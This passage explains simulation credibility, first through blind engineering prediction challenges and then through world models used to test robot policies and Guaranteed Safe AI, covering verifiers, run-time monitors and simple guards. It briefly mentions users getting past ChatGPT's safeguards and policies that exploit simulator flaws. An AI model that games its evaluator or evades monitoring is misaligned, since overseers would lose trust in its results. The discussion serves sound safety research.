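*The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed results. Sandia pulled apart 19 copies of a 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities, and 21 teams predicted the force, in kilonewtons (kN), as the bar stretched:

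| Stretch | Average measured force | Range of predictions | Predictions within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 7.88 kN | 7.47 to 9.38 kN | 19 of 21 |
| 0.50 mm | 8.16 kN | 4.76 to 9.95 kN | 17 of 21 |
| 0.75 mm | 8.20 kN | 0.58 to 9.45 kN | 11 of 20 |
| 1.00 mm | 6.54 kN | 0.03 to 8.96 kN | 1 of 20 |

Every team predicted where the bar would fail. Most also predicted the force well until the metal began to tear, but most simulated bars tore too early. The two most accurate teams had carefully fitted detailed models of the metal and used small elements.

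In the fourth challenge, which was harder, five teams from Sandia itself predicted the speed at which a falling punch would break through an aluminium structure (Kramer, Ivanoff and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge*). The best first predictions were off by 20% to 30%. The teams had fitted their models mainly to tests that pulled the metal apart, whereas the punch sheared it. One team reduced its error to 3% on its second attempt, but only after seeing how its first prediction compared with the experiment.

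The choice of data also mattered in a contest with 3D-printed gypsum, which breaks much like rock. In *The damage Mechanics challenge Results*, Morris, Pyrak-Nolte and colleagues (2024) report that the teams first practised on bars with known results. Errors ranged from a few per cent to more than 30%. The least accurate teams had relied on ultrasound, compression and splitting tests, while the most accurate had included bending tests like the one they had to predict. The material seemed much stiffer under ultrasound than in bending. The teams compared methods at a workshop before the blind phase, which used a new shape of notch.

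One team in the blind phase underestimated the average peak force by 2.5%, but its error in the displacement at that force was 13%, according to *Calibration and Validation of a Phase-Field Model of Brittle Fracture* (2024). The same pattern appears in the steel bars, where most teams predicted the peak force to within 5%. The force changes little near its peak, so a model that starts the crack too early can still get the peak force nearly right, but it will be much worse at predicting how far the part can stretch before it cracks.

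### Aircraft drag

In AIAA's first Drag Prediction Workshop, held in 2001, 18 participants used 13 codes to produce 38 solutions for a model airliner with only a wing and a fuselage. Results from three wind tunnels were already public, so the test was not blind, but the predictions at one fixed lift still differed by up to 270 drag counts. One count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001, and an airliner's total at cruise is usually a few hundred counts. The scatter was more than ten times what designers wanted, according to *Statistical Analysis of the AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop CFD Solutions*.

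*Summary of Data from the First AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop* notes that the predictions were fairly accurate on average, and concludes that well-validated codes are good enough for design decisions based on drag. But Laflin, in *AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop*, concludes that the workshop exposed shortcomings in the state of the art. The average is little help to a manufacturer that has only one team's answer and cannot tell where it falls in the scatter.

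The second workshop, in 2003, focused on the drag that engine housings and their mountings add, which is the difference between simulations with and without them. Designers often need such differences more than totals, and some errors cancel in the subtraction. The scatter between codes was much smaller than in 2001, though still larger than designers wanted. Refining the grids did not reduce it significantly, as it should have if discretisation error had been the main cause. Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from elsewhere, such as the turbulence models.

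Levy (2013) explains in *The CFD Drag Prediction Workshop Series* that the organisers also supplied baseline grids, partly to reduce the variation between participants. But they changed the task over the years, so the scatter in later rounds can't be compared directly with that in 2001. AIAA's *DPW-7 Expanding the Envelope* (2022) set a much harder problem for the seventh workshop. Near the speed of sound, shock waves can make the air separate from a wing, and participants had to predict how this would change the lift and pitching moment as the wing tilted further into the flow. AIAA planned a working group on the source of the scatter for the eighth workshop, in June 2026, so the cause was still unresolved 25 years after the first workshop.

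### A wind turbine in a wind tunnel

In 2000, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested a full-scale research turbine in a NASA wind tunnel measuring 80 by 120 feet (about 24 by 37 metres). Designers did not know the exact loads on their turbines, so they relied on safety factors that made the parts stronger than necessary. To test how well designers' models could predict those loads, NREL gave modellers from several countries the turbine's properties and the wind conditions, but none of the measurements.

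*NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) reports blind predictions for a wind turbine that were less accurate than those for aircraft. Even in the easiest conditions, with a steady wind blowing straight at the turbine and no stall, the predicted power ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value. At higher wind speeds, where the air separated from the blades and they stalled, it ranged from 30% to 275%.

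Stall is difficult to model, but the first range was for a turbine in a steady wind without stall. Established theory works fairly well in those conditions, so a large part of the spread probably came from the modellers' input data and choices.

### Cold water in a nuclear reactor

In some reactor accidents, cold water flows into the hot pressure vessel, and the sudden cooling can crack the steel. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Cold Leg Mixing Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2022) tested how well codes predict this flow. Researchers at Texas A&M University joined two tanks with a horizontal pipe, filled one with a heavier liquid to represent cold water, and opened a valve between them. The exercise began with 36 participants, but 19 of them, in 11 teams, submitted results. They used eight codes, with meshes of 200,000 to about half a billion points.

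Every team correctly predicted that the heavy liquid would form a layer beneath the light one in the pipe, but they all put the boundary between the layers too low, by more than the experimental uncertainty. Most also overestimated the speed of the flow. The downcomer, where the water runs down beside the vessel wall, is the region that matters most for deciding whether the steel could crack. Predictions there varied widely and most were far from the measurements, though the most detailed simulations did better.

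Averaging the teams' predictions would not have corrected the height of the boundary, because all the predictions were wrong in the same direction. However, an error shared by eight codes could also come from the measurement or the description of the experiment. The agency was surprised that the simulated velocities put the boundary at the right height while the simulated concentrations did not, and called for further investigation.

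The agency had a similarly disappointing result in an earlier exercise on gas mixing in a reactor containment building, where Andreani, Badillo and Kapulla (2016) found a large spread among 19 blind predictions.

### How much depends on the user

None of these exercises cleanly separates the effect of the user from that of the code, because teams usually choose their own software and settings. *Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Drag Prediction Workshop* (Hemsch, 2002) covers solutions from various developers and users, so the scatter includes both effects. To separate them, organisers would need several people to each run the same set of codes on the same problem.

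The steel-bar test is still strong evidence that results depend on the user. The teams' average errors in force over the whole test ranged from 3% to 41% of the peak force. The type of solver made much less difference. The error averaged 17.4% for teams that used explicit time-stepping and 14.5% for the rest.

Two teams used the same method for modelling cracks, the same type of criterion for when they start, and the same types of test data. At 1 mm, one team predicted 5.17 kN and the other 8.26 kN. The team with the lower prediction used elements twice as large, among other differences.

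Some of the variation came from simple mistakes. Six of the 21 teams found mistakes in their submissions after seeing the results. One had entered the steel's stiffness in the wrong direction relative to the printing and left the bar free to twist. Correcting both mistakes reduced its prediction error at 0.25 mm from 19% to 8%. Others had read results from the wrong place in the model or misunderstood a question. According to Kramer and colleagues, other teams probably made mistakes that nobody found.

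It is less clear how much experience helps. Seven of the teams were made up of students on a university course, and Spear, Czabaj and colleagues report that three of these ranked in the top five for either force or local strain. But the students had professors to guide them and shared some information, and Kramer and colleagues noticed the most improvement among teams that had taken part in earlier challenges.

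### Whether the uncertainty ranges contained the measurement

In the third fracture challenge, teams could report a range as well as a best estimate. The range ran from the force that 20% of the bars would fall below to the force that 80% would fall below. Ten teams gave complete ranges at all four displacements, for a total of 40. Only ten of the 40 ranges contained the average measured force, though nearly all would have if they had been accurate.

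Three of the 30 misses were by less than 0.01 kN, but others were much larger. At 1 mm, one team gave a range of 7.74 to 7.76 kN, when the measured average was 6.54 kN.

More sophisticated methods did not necessarily give better ranges. One team used Bayesian inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo to estimate the uncertainty in the steel's properties, and none of its four ranges contained the average. The team had entered one of those properties in the wrong direction, a possibility its uncertainty analysis did not cover. After it corrected the mistake, one of the four ranges contained the average.

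The second challenge had similar results. Teams gave ranges for 69 of their predictions, and at least 36 of these did not overlap the measurements. A range can also be too wide to help. One team correctly predicted a force of about 20 kN but gave a range of 10 to 25 kN, which could lead an engineer to make the part much stronger than it needs to be.

Many teams give no range. Nine of the 21 teams in the third challenge gave none, and six of the 11 in the cold-water exercise did not analyse their uncertainties. Every submission to an earlier Nuclear Energy Agency exercise on mixing included uncertainty bands, so asking for them is feasible.

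These results suggest that engineers should treat a calculated range as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, unless the same team's earlier ranges have contained the measured results in blind tests. A range is more likely to contain the measured result when the new case closely resembles earlier ones, as with the National Ignition Facility's prediction in 2022.

### Whether predictions have improved

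Predictions improved over the first three fracture challenges. Kramer and colleagues attribute the progress in the second to more data and to experience from the first. The third was also easier in one respect, because every bar failed in the same way, whereas the earlier parts could crack along two competing paths. Errors grew when the fourth challenge moved to shearing, so the teams' improvement did not carry over fully to a different type of failure.

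Predictions in the drag workshops improved in a similar way between the first two rounds, and the workshops then moved on to harder flows. Organisers have good reason to do this, since they learn little from a problem that everyone can solve. But results from successive rounds can then understate progress on the original problem. Repeating an old type of problem with a new, unseen object would measure that progress better.

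### Whether contests are a fair sample

Contests probably make simulation look less accurate than it is in routine industrial work. The organisers choose difficult problems, and most of the teams are volunteers with little time. Some teams in the third fracture challenge admitted that they had checked their work less thoroughly because nothing depended on it. A manufacturer that has tested similar parts for decades should be much better at predicting how its next one will behave. A second analyst may also review or repeat the manufacturer's predictions, which would catch some of the mistakes described above.

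Other features of contests make the task easier. The fracture teams received test data for steel printed in the same batch as the bars, and detailed scans of the bars themselves. Most engineers have much less information about the parts they analyse. Teams can also drop out, as nearly half of the participants in the cold-water exercise did. If struggling participants were more likely to leave, the published results are better than the full set would have been.

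Companies rarely publish their blind predictions, successful or not, so outsiders cannot tell how much better they do than entrants in public contests. A regulator or customer could ask a company for all its past predictions of a particular type, with the date of each and the later measurement. This record would be more relevant to the company's next simulation than the results of any public contest.

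## Applying simulation standards to learned models

The modellers in those blind tests often disagreed, but they all started from equations for the physics. Developers of a learned simulator instead train a neural network on recordings or measurements until it predicts what usually comes next. Robotics companies and carmakers increasingly want to use world models of this kind to test a policy, the program that chooses a robot's or car's actions. The policy picks an action, the world model generates the next frame of video, and the policy responds to that frame. At the end, a person or another AI model judges whether the policy succeeded. World models are also central to Guaranteed Safe AI, a set of proposals for proving that AI systems are safe.

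### What changes without equations

A network trained only on data has no exact solution to compare with, so engineers cannot use manufactured solutions or check the order of accuracy. They can still look for ordinary software bugs, but they have to rely mostly on validation. They also have no reliable theory to justify extrapolating.

The training data determine where a learned model works, and the limits can be hard to see. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 steel brackets. Its designers always made the bracket thicker when the load was heavier, so every bracket sagged by about 10 mm. A network could fit these records closely by predicting 10 mm every time, and it would also pass a test on records held back from training. But the records include no thin brackets under heavy loads. If the load on a bracket doubles and its thickness stays the same, it sags by about 20 mm, while the network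 still predicts 10 mm.

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call this problem the action-coverage gap. A world model learns the probability of the next observation o′, given the current observation o and an action a:

p(o′ | o, a)

The simulator learns only from the combinations of o and a in the recordings. Most driving data come from competent drivers, who rarely brake too late or steer towards a wall. A faulty driving policy might do either, so the simulator may be least accurate for the policies that the test is meant to detect.

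Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without being able to predict how worse visibility would affect a particular car's safety.

Engineers can measure part of the gap between a generative world model and reality. They can replay recorded actions in the model, or run the same policy in the model and on a real robot, and compare the results. Oefinger and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call the gap "immeasurable" because no recording exists of the futures the model generates. Engineers cannot make these comparisons for every possible future, but the same is true of a physics simulation outside its validation domain.

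### NASA's guidance on AI models

NASA's handbook on models and simulations, approved in February 2026, has a new section on AI. The agency's modelling standard should suit most cases in which an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, or contributes significantly to that prediction. It is less relevant to chatbots, image generators and transcription tools. A machine-learning surrogate used for a critical decision is subject to the same credibility and risk assessments as any other model. It also inherits every limitation of the simulation it imitates.

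Analysts have to explain where the training data came from, what choices they made in building and training the model, and how well it performs on validation data that are independent of the training data. NASA considers the training data perhaps the most important part, and suggests evidence on four points:

- There are enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence the application needs.
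- The data include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.
- The analysts have looked for coincidental patterns.
- The data are not so clean that the model fails on noisy real inputs.

The bracket records would fail on the third point because the constant 10 mm reflects the designers' habits, not the physics. The first point suits small statistical models better than large networks, which can predict well even when the data do not determine each parameter.

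NASA also recommends providing evidence that the network's size suits the problem, because a network that is too simple cannot reproduce the system's behaviour and one that is too complex may learn coincidences.

Much of this evidence is unavailable for commercial models. NASA warns that analysts may be unable to examine such a model or its training data, and that even "open" models often come with only their weights, the numbers set by training. This can make evaluation "difficult or impossible". An engineer can still compare a closed model's predictions with measurements, but if those measurements were public, the developer may have trained the model on them. Measurements taken after training ended avoid this problem.

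As with NASA's other simulations, none of this is binding unless a programme adopts the standard.

### Rules for cars and medicines

Carmakers already face binding rules on simulation. Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated driving system can support its case with virtual tests, but it must show that its simulation tools are credible. It must address what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what expertise their users need, and whether they suit the driving conditions in question. The evidence includes verification, validation against physical tests, and an uncertainty analysis. UN Regulation No. 171 sets similar requirements for manufacturers seeking approval for driver-assistance systems that leave a human in charge.

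Both regulations cover simulation tools in general and have no separate tests for world models. According to Oefinger and colleagues, every existing procedure for accrediting a simulator assumes that the simulator is based on physics. A carmaker that wanted to rely on a world model would therefore have to work out for itself what some of the requirements, such as code verification, mean for a neural network.

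In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines. Its seven steps closely follow the ASME VVUQ 40 procedure for medical devices, including the ratings for the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.

In one of the FDA's examples, a model decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose and which need monitoring in hospital for a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both rated high, because the model alone makes the decision and a mistake could kill someone. In another, a model checks how full each vial is, but its influence is lower because the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before release.

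The company has to show that its training data are relevant and reliable, and test the model on independent data. If the model falls short, the company can gather more data, change the model, or add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. FDA guidance does not bind companies, but a company that ignores it risks having its evidence rejected.

ASME's VVUQ 70 subcommittee is still working on ways to assess machine-learning models of mechanical systems and processes. Any standard it publishes would be voluntary unless a regulator or contract required it.

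### A ladder for world models

Oefinger and colleagues propose a set of requirements specifically for generative world models, which they call an admissibility ladder. It adapts two principles from existing practice. A simulator needs to be accurate enough for its stated use, and its developers need to declare the conditions in which it works. A model has to meet the requirements of each level before it can reach the next:

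| Level | What the developer must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Generation quality | The video is realistic and stable | Scores for visual quality |
| L1: Action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | Tests of whether the simulation follows commands |
| L2: Envelope-declared | The simulation reacts realistically within stated conditions and for a stated time | Comparisons with real behaviour, and a detector that refuses inputs outside the limits |
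| L3: Failure-attributable | The developer can tell whether the policy or the simulator caused a failure | Known signs of simulator failure, calibrated against real failures |
| L4: Verdict-transfer-validated | Policies that do well in the simulation also do well in reality, within the stated limits | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

L0 is only an entry requirement, because a realistic video may show the wrong response to an action. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "plausible" and "controllable" models.

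L1 shows that the simulated world responds to the policy, but not that it responds correctly. A simulated car could turn left whenever the policy steers left and still take the corner at a speed that would make a real car skid.

L2 addresses this by requiring comparisons with real behaviour. It is difficult to detect when a test has left the conditions covered by the training data. One option is conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, and that assumption is in doubt here. Another option is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, as the teams in the cold-water exercise did. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that no detection procedure yet works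 across different types of robot.

At L3, when a simulated car hits a pedestrian, the policy may have failed to brake, or the world model may have made the pedestrian appear out of nowhere. Telling these causes apart requires scarce data on real failures, such as records of when safety drivers had to take over.

A result counts as evidence of safety only at L4, and only within the limits declared at L2. The ladder is a voluntary proposal, and Oefinger and colleagues say they have not yet established whether its levels are sufficient or in the right order.

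### Better video, worse driving

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. Each model received a commanded path and generated a video of the drive. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

| Level | Measure | Vista | Epona |
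|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Difference from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| L0 | The same, with more weight on motion (CD-FVD, lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| L0 | Difference from real driving paths (FTD, lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| L1 | Clips in which the car made the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| L1 | Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
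| L1 | Clips that ended within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
| L2 | Longest time for which the average error stayed within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista scored better on both video measures of image quality, but Epona followed commands much better. Choosing between them by image quality would therefore have led to the wrong simulator for testing a policy.

Two models show that image quality and command-following can diverge, but are too few to show how often. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Oefinger and colleagues scored Vista on videos that another team had released but generated Epona's videos themselves, after converting the commands to its format. The network used to score the videos had an average error of 0.77 m on real clips, which is too small to explain the gap between the models.

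Both models passed L1 because it only required them to do better than chance, which was one in eight. Vista passed even though it made the wrong manoeuvre in two-thirds of the clips. Both models were poor at starting and stopping, which is a serious weakness in a simulator for testing whether a car brakes in time.

The time limits in the last row are also generous. The 1.8 m threshold is half the width of a US lane, but it applies to the error averaged over the path up to that time. For Epona, the average grew at a roughly steady 0.53 m per second, so the error at the end of the path was about twice the average. After 3.2 seconds, the simulated car would typically have been about 3.4 m from its commanded position, though some of that distance may have been along the lane rather than across it.

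Oefinger and colleagues did not test the upper levels, L3 and L4. At L2, they measured only how long each model followed its commands. They did not compare the simulated motion with real vehicle dynamics or test whether either model could reject unfamiliar inputs.

### Simulated and real success rates

Robotics researchers have measured the correlation that L4 requires, but without first establishing the lower levels. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced a test, later named WorldGym, in which policies control a robot arm inside a video world model. The test underestimated how well policies performed on actions like those in the training data and overestimated how well they performed on unfamiliar actions, but it ranked the policies correctly. Overestimation is the more dangerous error because it makes an untested policy look safer than it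 is.

PaperNotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the 2026 version, gives these success rates over 17 tasks:

| Policy | Real robot | World model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |

The averages are close, but errors on individual tasks can cancel out. The summary gives a correlation of 0.78 across tasks, where 1 would mean that the simulated and real rates lie exactly on a rising straight line.

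In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) tested the same three policies on the same 17 tasks in five other world models. The correlations were lower, from 0.49 to 0.62, and much of this agreement came from correctly rating OpenVLA far above the other two policies. For RT-1-X alone, the correlation across tasks was between 0.01 and 0.24, so the world models could barely predict which tasks it would succeed at.

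The results also depended on a numerical setting, the number of steps these models take to refine each frame from random noise. Using fewer steps saves computing time. When Scardecchia and Yang reduced the number from ten to two, the correlation for three of the models fell to between 0.15 and 0.21, and those models wrongly ranked Octo above OpenVLA. The other two, which had been trained to make future frames easier to predict, kept correlations of 0.51 and 0.67 and still ranked OpenVLA above Octo.

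This resembles the error from a coarse mesh, and engineers can check for it similarly, by repeating the evaluation with more steps to see whether the answer changes. Part of solution verification therefore still applies to learned simulators, although the admissibility ladder doesn't include such a check.

The judge that decides whether each simulated attempt succeeded also introduces errors. Scardecchia and Yang used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, and first tested it on 48 recordings of real robots. It labelled all 24 successes correctly but also labelled six of the 24 failures as successes. At that rate, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed 25% of the time, even in a perfect world model.

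Other teams report much closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models on the same combinations.

But a high correlation does not mean that the success rates are right. With success rates in per cent, the line that best fits ProWorld's results is:

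simulated rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.5

According to this line, a policy that never succeeds in reality would score about 10% in the simulator. Adding recordings of failed attempts to the training data lowered that score from about 18%, but barely changed the correlation, which rose from 0.93 to 0.95. A simulator like this can help a developer choose the better of two policies, just as a simulation can identify the worst-case knee implant without predicting its stress exactly. To decide whether a policy is safe enough to use, the developer needs the actual success rate, and so would have to correct the simulator's bias and report the remaining uncertainty.

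Good agreement on one task may not carry over to another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on two real-robot tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and found that which model was most accurate depended on the task and the metric. One model's error in identifying the stage at which policies failed was 0.83 for sweeping and 0.40 for collecting clothes.

Agreement also depends on which policies the researchers test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. The risk grows if developers use the simulator to train or select policies, because this favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. Developers can guard against this by running some of the highest-scoring policies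 on real robots, along with some known to fail, and checking the correlation again each time the policies change.

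## What the discipline implies for world models used to guarantee AI safety

A developer who compares robot policies in a world model can still try the best ones on a real robot. Guaranteed Safe AI would use world models for a harder task, because software would have to prove that an action was safe in the world model before an AI system could take it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot justify enough trust in the most dangerous AI systems, because testers can miss serious failures. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had spent months evaluating it.

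### The proposal

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three components besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if they pass verification.

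Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
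| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The video simulators in the previous section are at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that language models can write world models as readable programs, which could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4.

These levels describe how people build and inspect a model, and none explicitly requires validation against new measurements. A program can match its specification exactly even when the specification is wrong. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit for world models written as verified code, where any remaining error is in the specification or in how the system perceives its surroundings.

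Under the definition of Guaranteed Safe AI, the world model should cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the safety specification. Where feasible, it should also overestimate the range of possible outcomes instead of predicting the exact one. For example, a self-driving car's world model could list everything a pedestrian might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would have to show that the car's plan is safe in every case.

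### Open-ended uses

Engineers decide what a model can leave out by looking at its context of use. NASA recommends modelling only the interactions that are relevant to the intended use. The bracket model can ignore the colour of the paint because the question is how far the tip sinks. Nobody can list the relevant interactions for a general AI assistant, because its users may ask it to do almost anything. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) similarly argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that engineers cannot anticipate the specific hazards of general-purpose AI because they don't know where people will deploy it.

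The same problem affects validation. NASA's top level requires agreement with the real system across its full range of operation, and under Oefinger and colleagues' admissibility ladder, a simulated result counts as evidence only within declared limits. A general AI system has no clear range of operation, and its actions can create new conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume they will. NASA also requires guidance on when changes to the real system make a model obsolete. A world model of an economy could become obsolete because the AI's use of it changed the economy.

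Supporters of the proposal mostly answer by aiming at narrower uses, with a separate world model for each, which fits engineering practice much better. They also hope to save money by reusing a world model for new AI systems. This needs care because a new system may steer the world into conditions that the earlier validation did not cover, even if the task is the same.

### Estimated errors and guaranteed limits

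The bracket shows how a proof can depend on validation. Suppose a verifier must prove that the tip sinks by less than 12 mm. If the steel's modulus is between 190 and 210 GPa, bending contributes at most 10.5 mm. Before any test, the engineer knows only that the clamp adds between 0 and 2 mm, so the worst case is 12.5 mm and the proof fails. If the engineer then establishes from the validation test that the clamp adds at most 1.07 mm, the worst case falls to 11.57 mm and the proof succeeds.

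The arithmetic is certain, but the 1.07 mm is the top of a 95% range, so there is about a one in 40 chance that the true figure is higher. A proof needs a limit that always holds, which an experiment can't provide because its estimates come with only some level of confidence. The engineer could choose a more cautious limit, but at 1.5 mm the worst case reaches 12 mm and the proof fails again.

Blind tests such as the Sandia fracture challenges suggest that people usually set such limits too narrowly.

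Proofs do have an advantage when engineers combine models. Barbedienne and colleagues found that existing credibility schemes have no systematic way to assess the combined model. In the earlier example of a motor on a bracket, a 3% error in each model made the simulation underestimate the vibration by 40%. A verifier that carried both 3% limits through the formula would have given a worst case equal to the true vibration. This works only if neither model's error exceeds 3%.

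### How often the model can be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and give a simple formula for the effect. Suppose a verifier has proved that a plan is safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then in the real world:

probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.0001, the model is right 99.99% of the time. Over 10,000 steps, this gives:

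0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only 37%. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would take 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. The real probability could be much higher, since many model errors do no harm, but this calculation cannot show that. The formula also assumes that ε still applies at each step after the model has been right at every earlier step. Without that assumption, the guaranteed minimum is 1 − nε, which is zero here.

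To guarantee 99.9% over the same 10,000 steps, ε must be about one in ten million. Engineers could try to demonstrate this by comparing the model with reality. After N trials with no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/N, so they would need about 30 million error-free trials.

Those trials must also be a random sample of the conditions of use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this is demanding, because the tests have to reproduce the real environment, include each kind of situation as often as it occurs in use, and reliably distinguish success from failure.

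Aircraft makers face an even stricter target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would take around 115,000 years to demonstrate by testing alone. They manage because they also understand how the aircraft's systems work. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, with no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has about a 50% chance of lasting another n. If engineers were already 95% confident that it had no faults, it would probably last another 10n. So 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to support a first year with 100,000 hours of use, and that year's experience would then support the next.

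This is a good argument for the higher levels of world model. If a model rests on well-established physics and experts have audited it, developers have grounds for confidence before testing begins. A black-box simulator provides no such grounds, so developers would have to rely almost entirely on testing.

### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that its proofs can apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson adds that accurate models would need very detailed data about starting conditions, and that any guarantees would cover short periods at best.

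Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on the subject, answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Ammann's main reply is that a conservative model can be correct without being exact. If it implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it does not need to predict the exact temperature or start from complete data. Engineers use the same approach when they treat the clamp's effect as an interval.

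But an interval covers only the effects that someone has included. If the range for the bracket had accounted only for uncertainty in the steel, it would have been 9.5 to 10.5 mm and would have missed the measured deflection of 10.6 mm.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and useful. That is too sweeping, since useful limits are easy to find for a well-tested bracket, though they were much harder to find for Sandia's storage tanks, even for a team trying to be cautious.

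One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The designers represented the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this simplification has no certified limit on its error. The model suits its purpose but could not support a proof.

Ammann also argues that guarantees over short periods can be enough. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler backup can take over. The verifier only has to show that the next two steps will leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover.

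With ε at 0.0001, the guarantee over ten steps is 99.9%. But after 1,000 ten-step periods it falls to 37%, unless something catches the model's errors along the way.

**Run-time monitoring.** The proposed monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup when they differ. If the monitor and backup prevent harm from 999 of every 1,000 model errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls to one in ten million steps, which is enough for the 99.9% guarantee over 10,000 steps.

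It is hard to show that the monitor is that good. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one error in 1,000, engineers would have to see it catch about 3,000 in a row. If the model makes one error every 10,000 steps, they would have to run it for about 30 million steps, the same number as before. Engineers can save time by introducing errors deliberately, but those may be easier to catch than the ones that occur in use.

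A guarantee that depends on a model needs checks like those in aviation, where airlines report incidents and regulators order repairs long after an aircraft has been certified. This practice suggests that Hatfield-Dodds, who supports monitoring, is wrong to say it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee.

A warning must also come early enough to act on, and there must be a safe state to return to. No backup could have saved the Sleipner platform once its wall had cracked.

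### Simple guards

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". They prefer to surround the AI, which they also do not trust, with simpler safety systems, or guards, that engineers can check by conventional methods. For example, an ordinary navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a fixed block of airspace. A driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track, where it would not have to recognise pedestrians.

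A model of how the world works is different from a model of what is around the system at the moment. A car's guard can use well-tested physics for braking and friction, but it also needs the pedestrians' locations. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never worked out her path. A proof based on a perfect model of how cars and pedestrians move would not have prevented this.

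Simple guards also have drawbacks. Automatic emergency braking can stop a car unnecessarily and does not deal with every kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers of protection.

A well-chosen guard can make a complicated world model unnecessary. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that uses a model of how molecules cause disease to decide whether a DNA sequence is safe to make. For viruses, Ammann suggests a narrower check that would reject any sequence whose proteins could help a virus enter human cells. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover toxins, which the original example includes.

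Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, suggests a simpler approach in which a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board could supply. The machine would need no model of biology, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

### How the British programme changed

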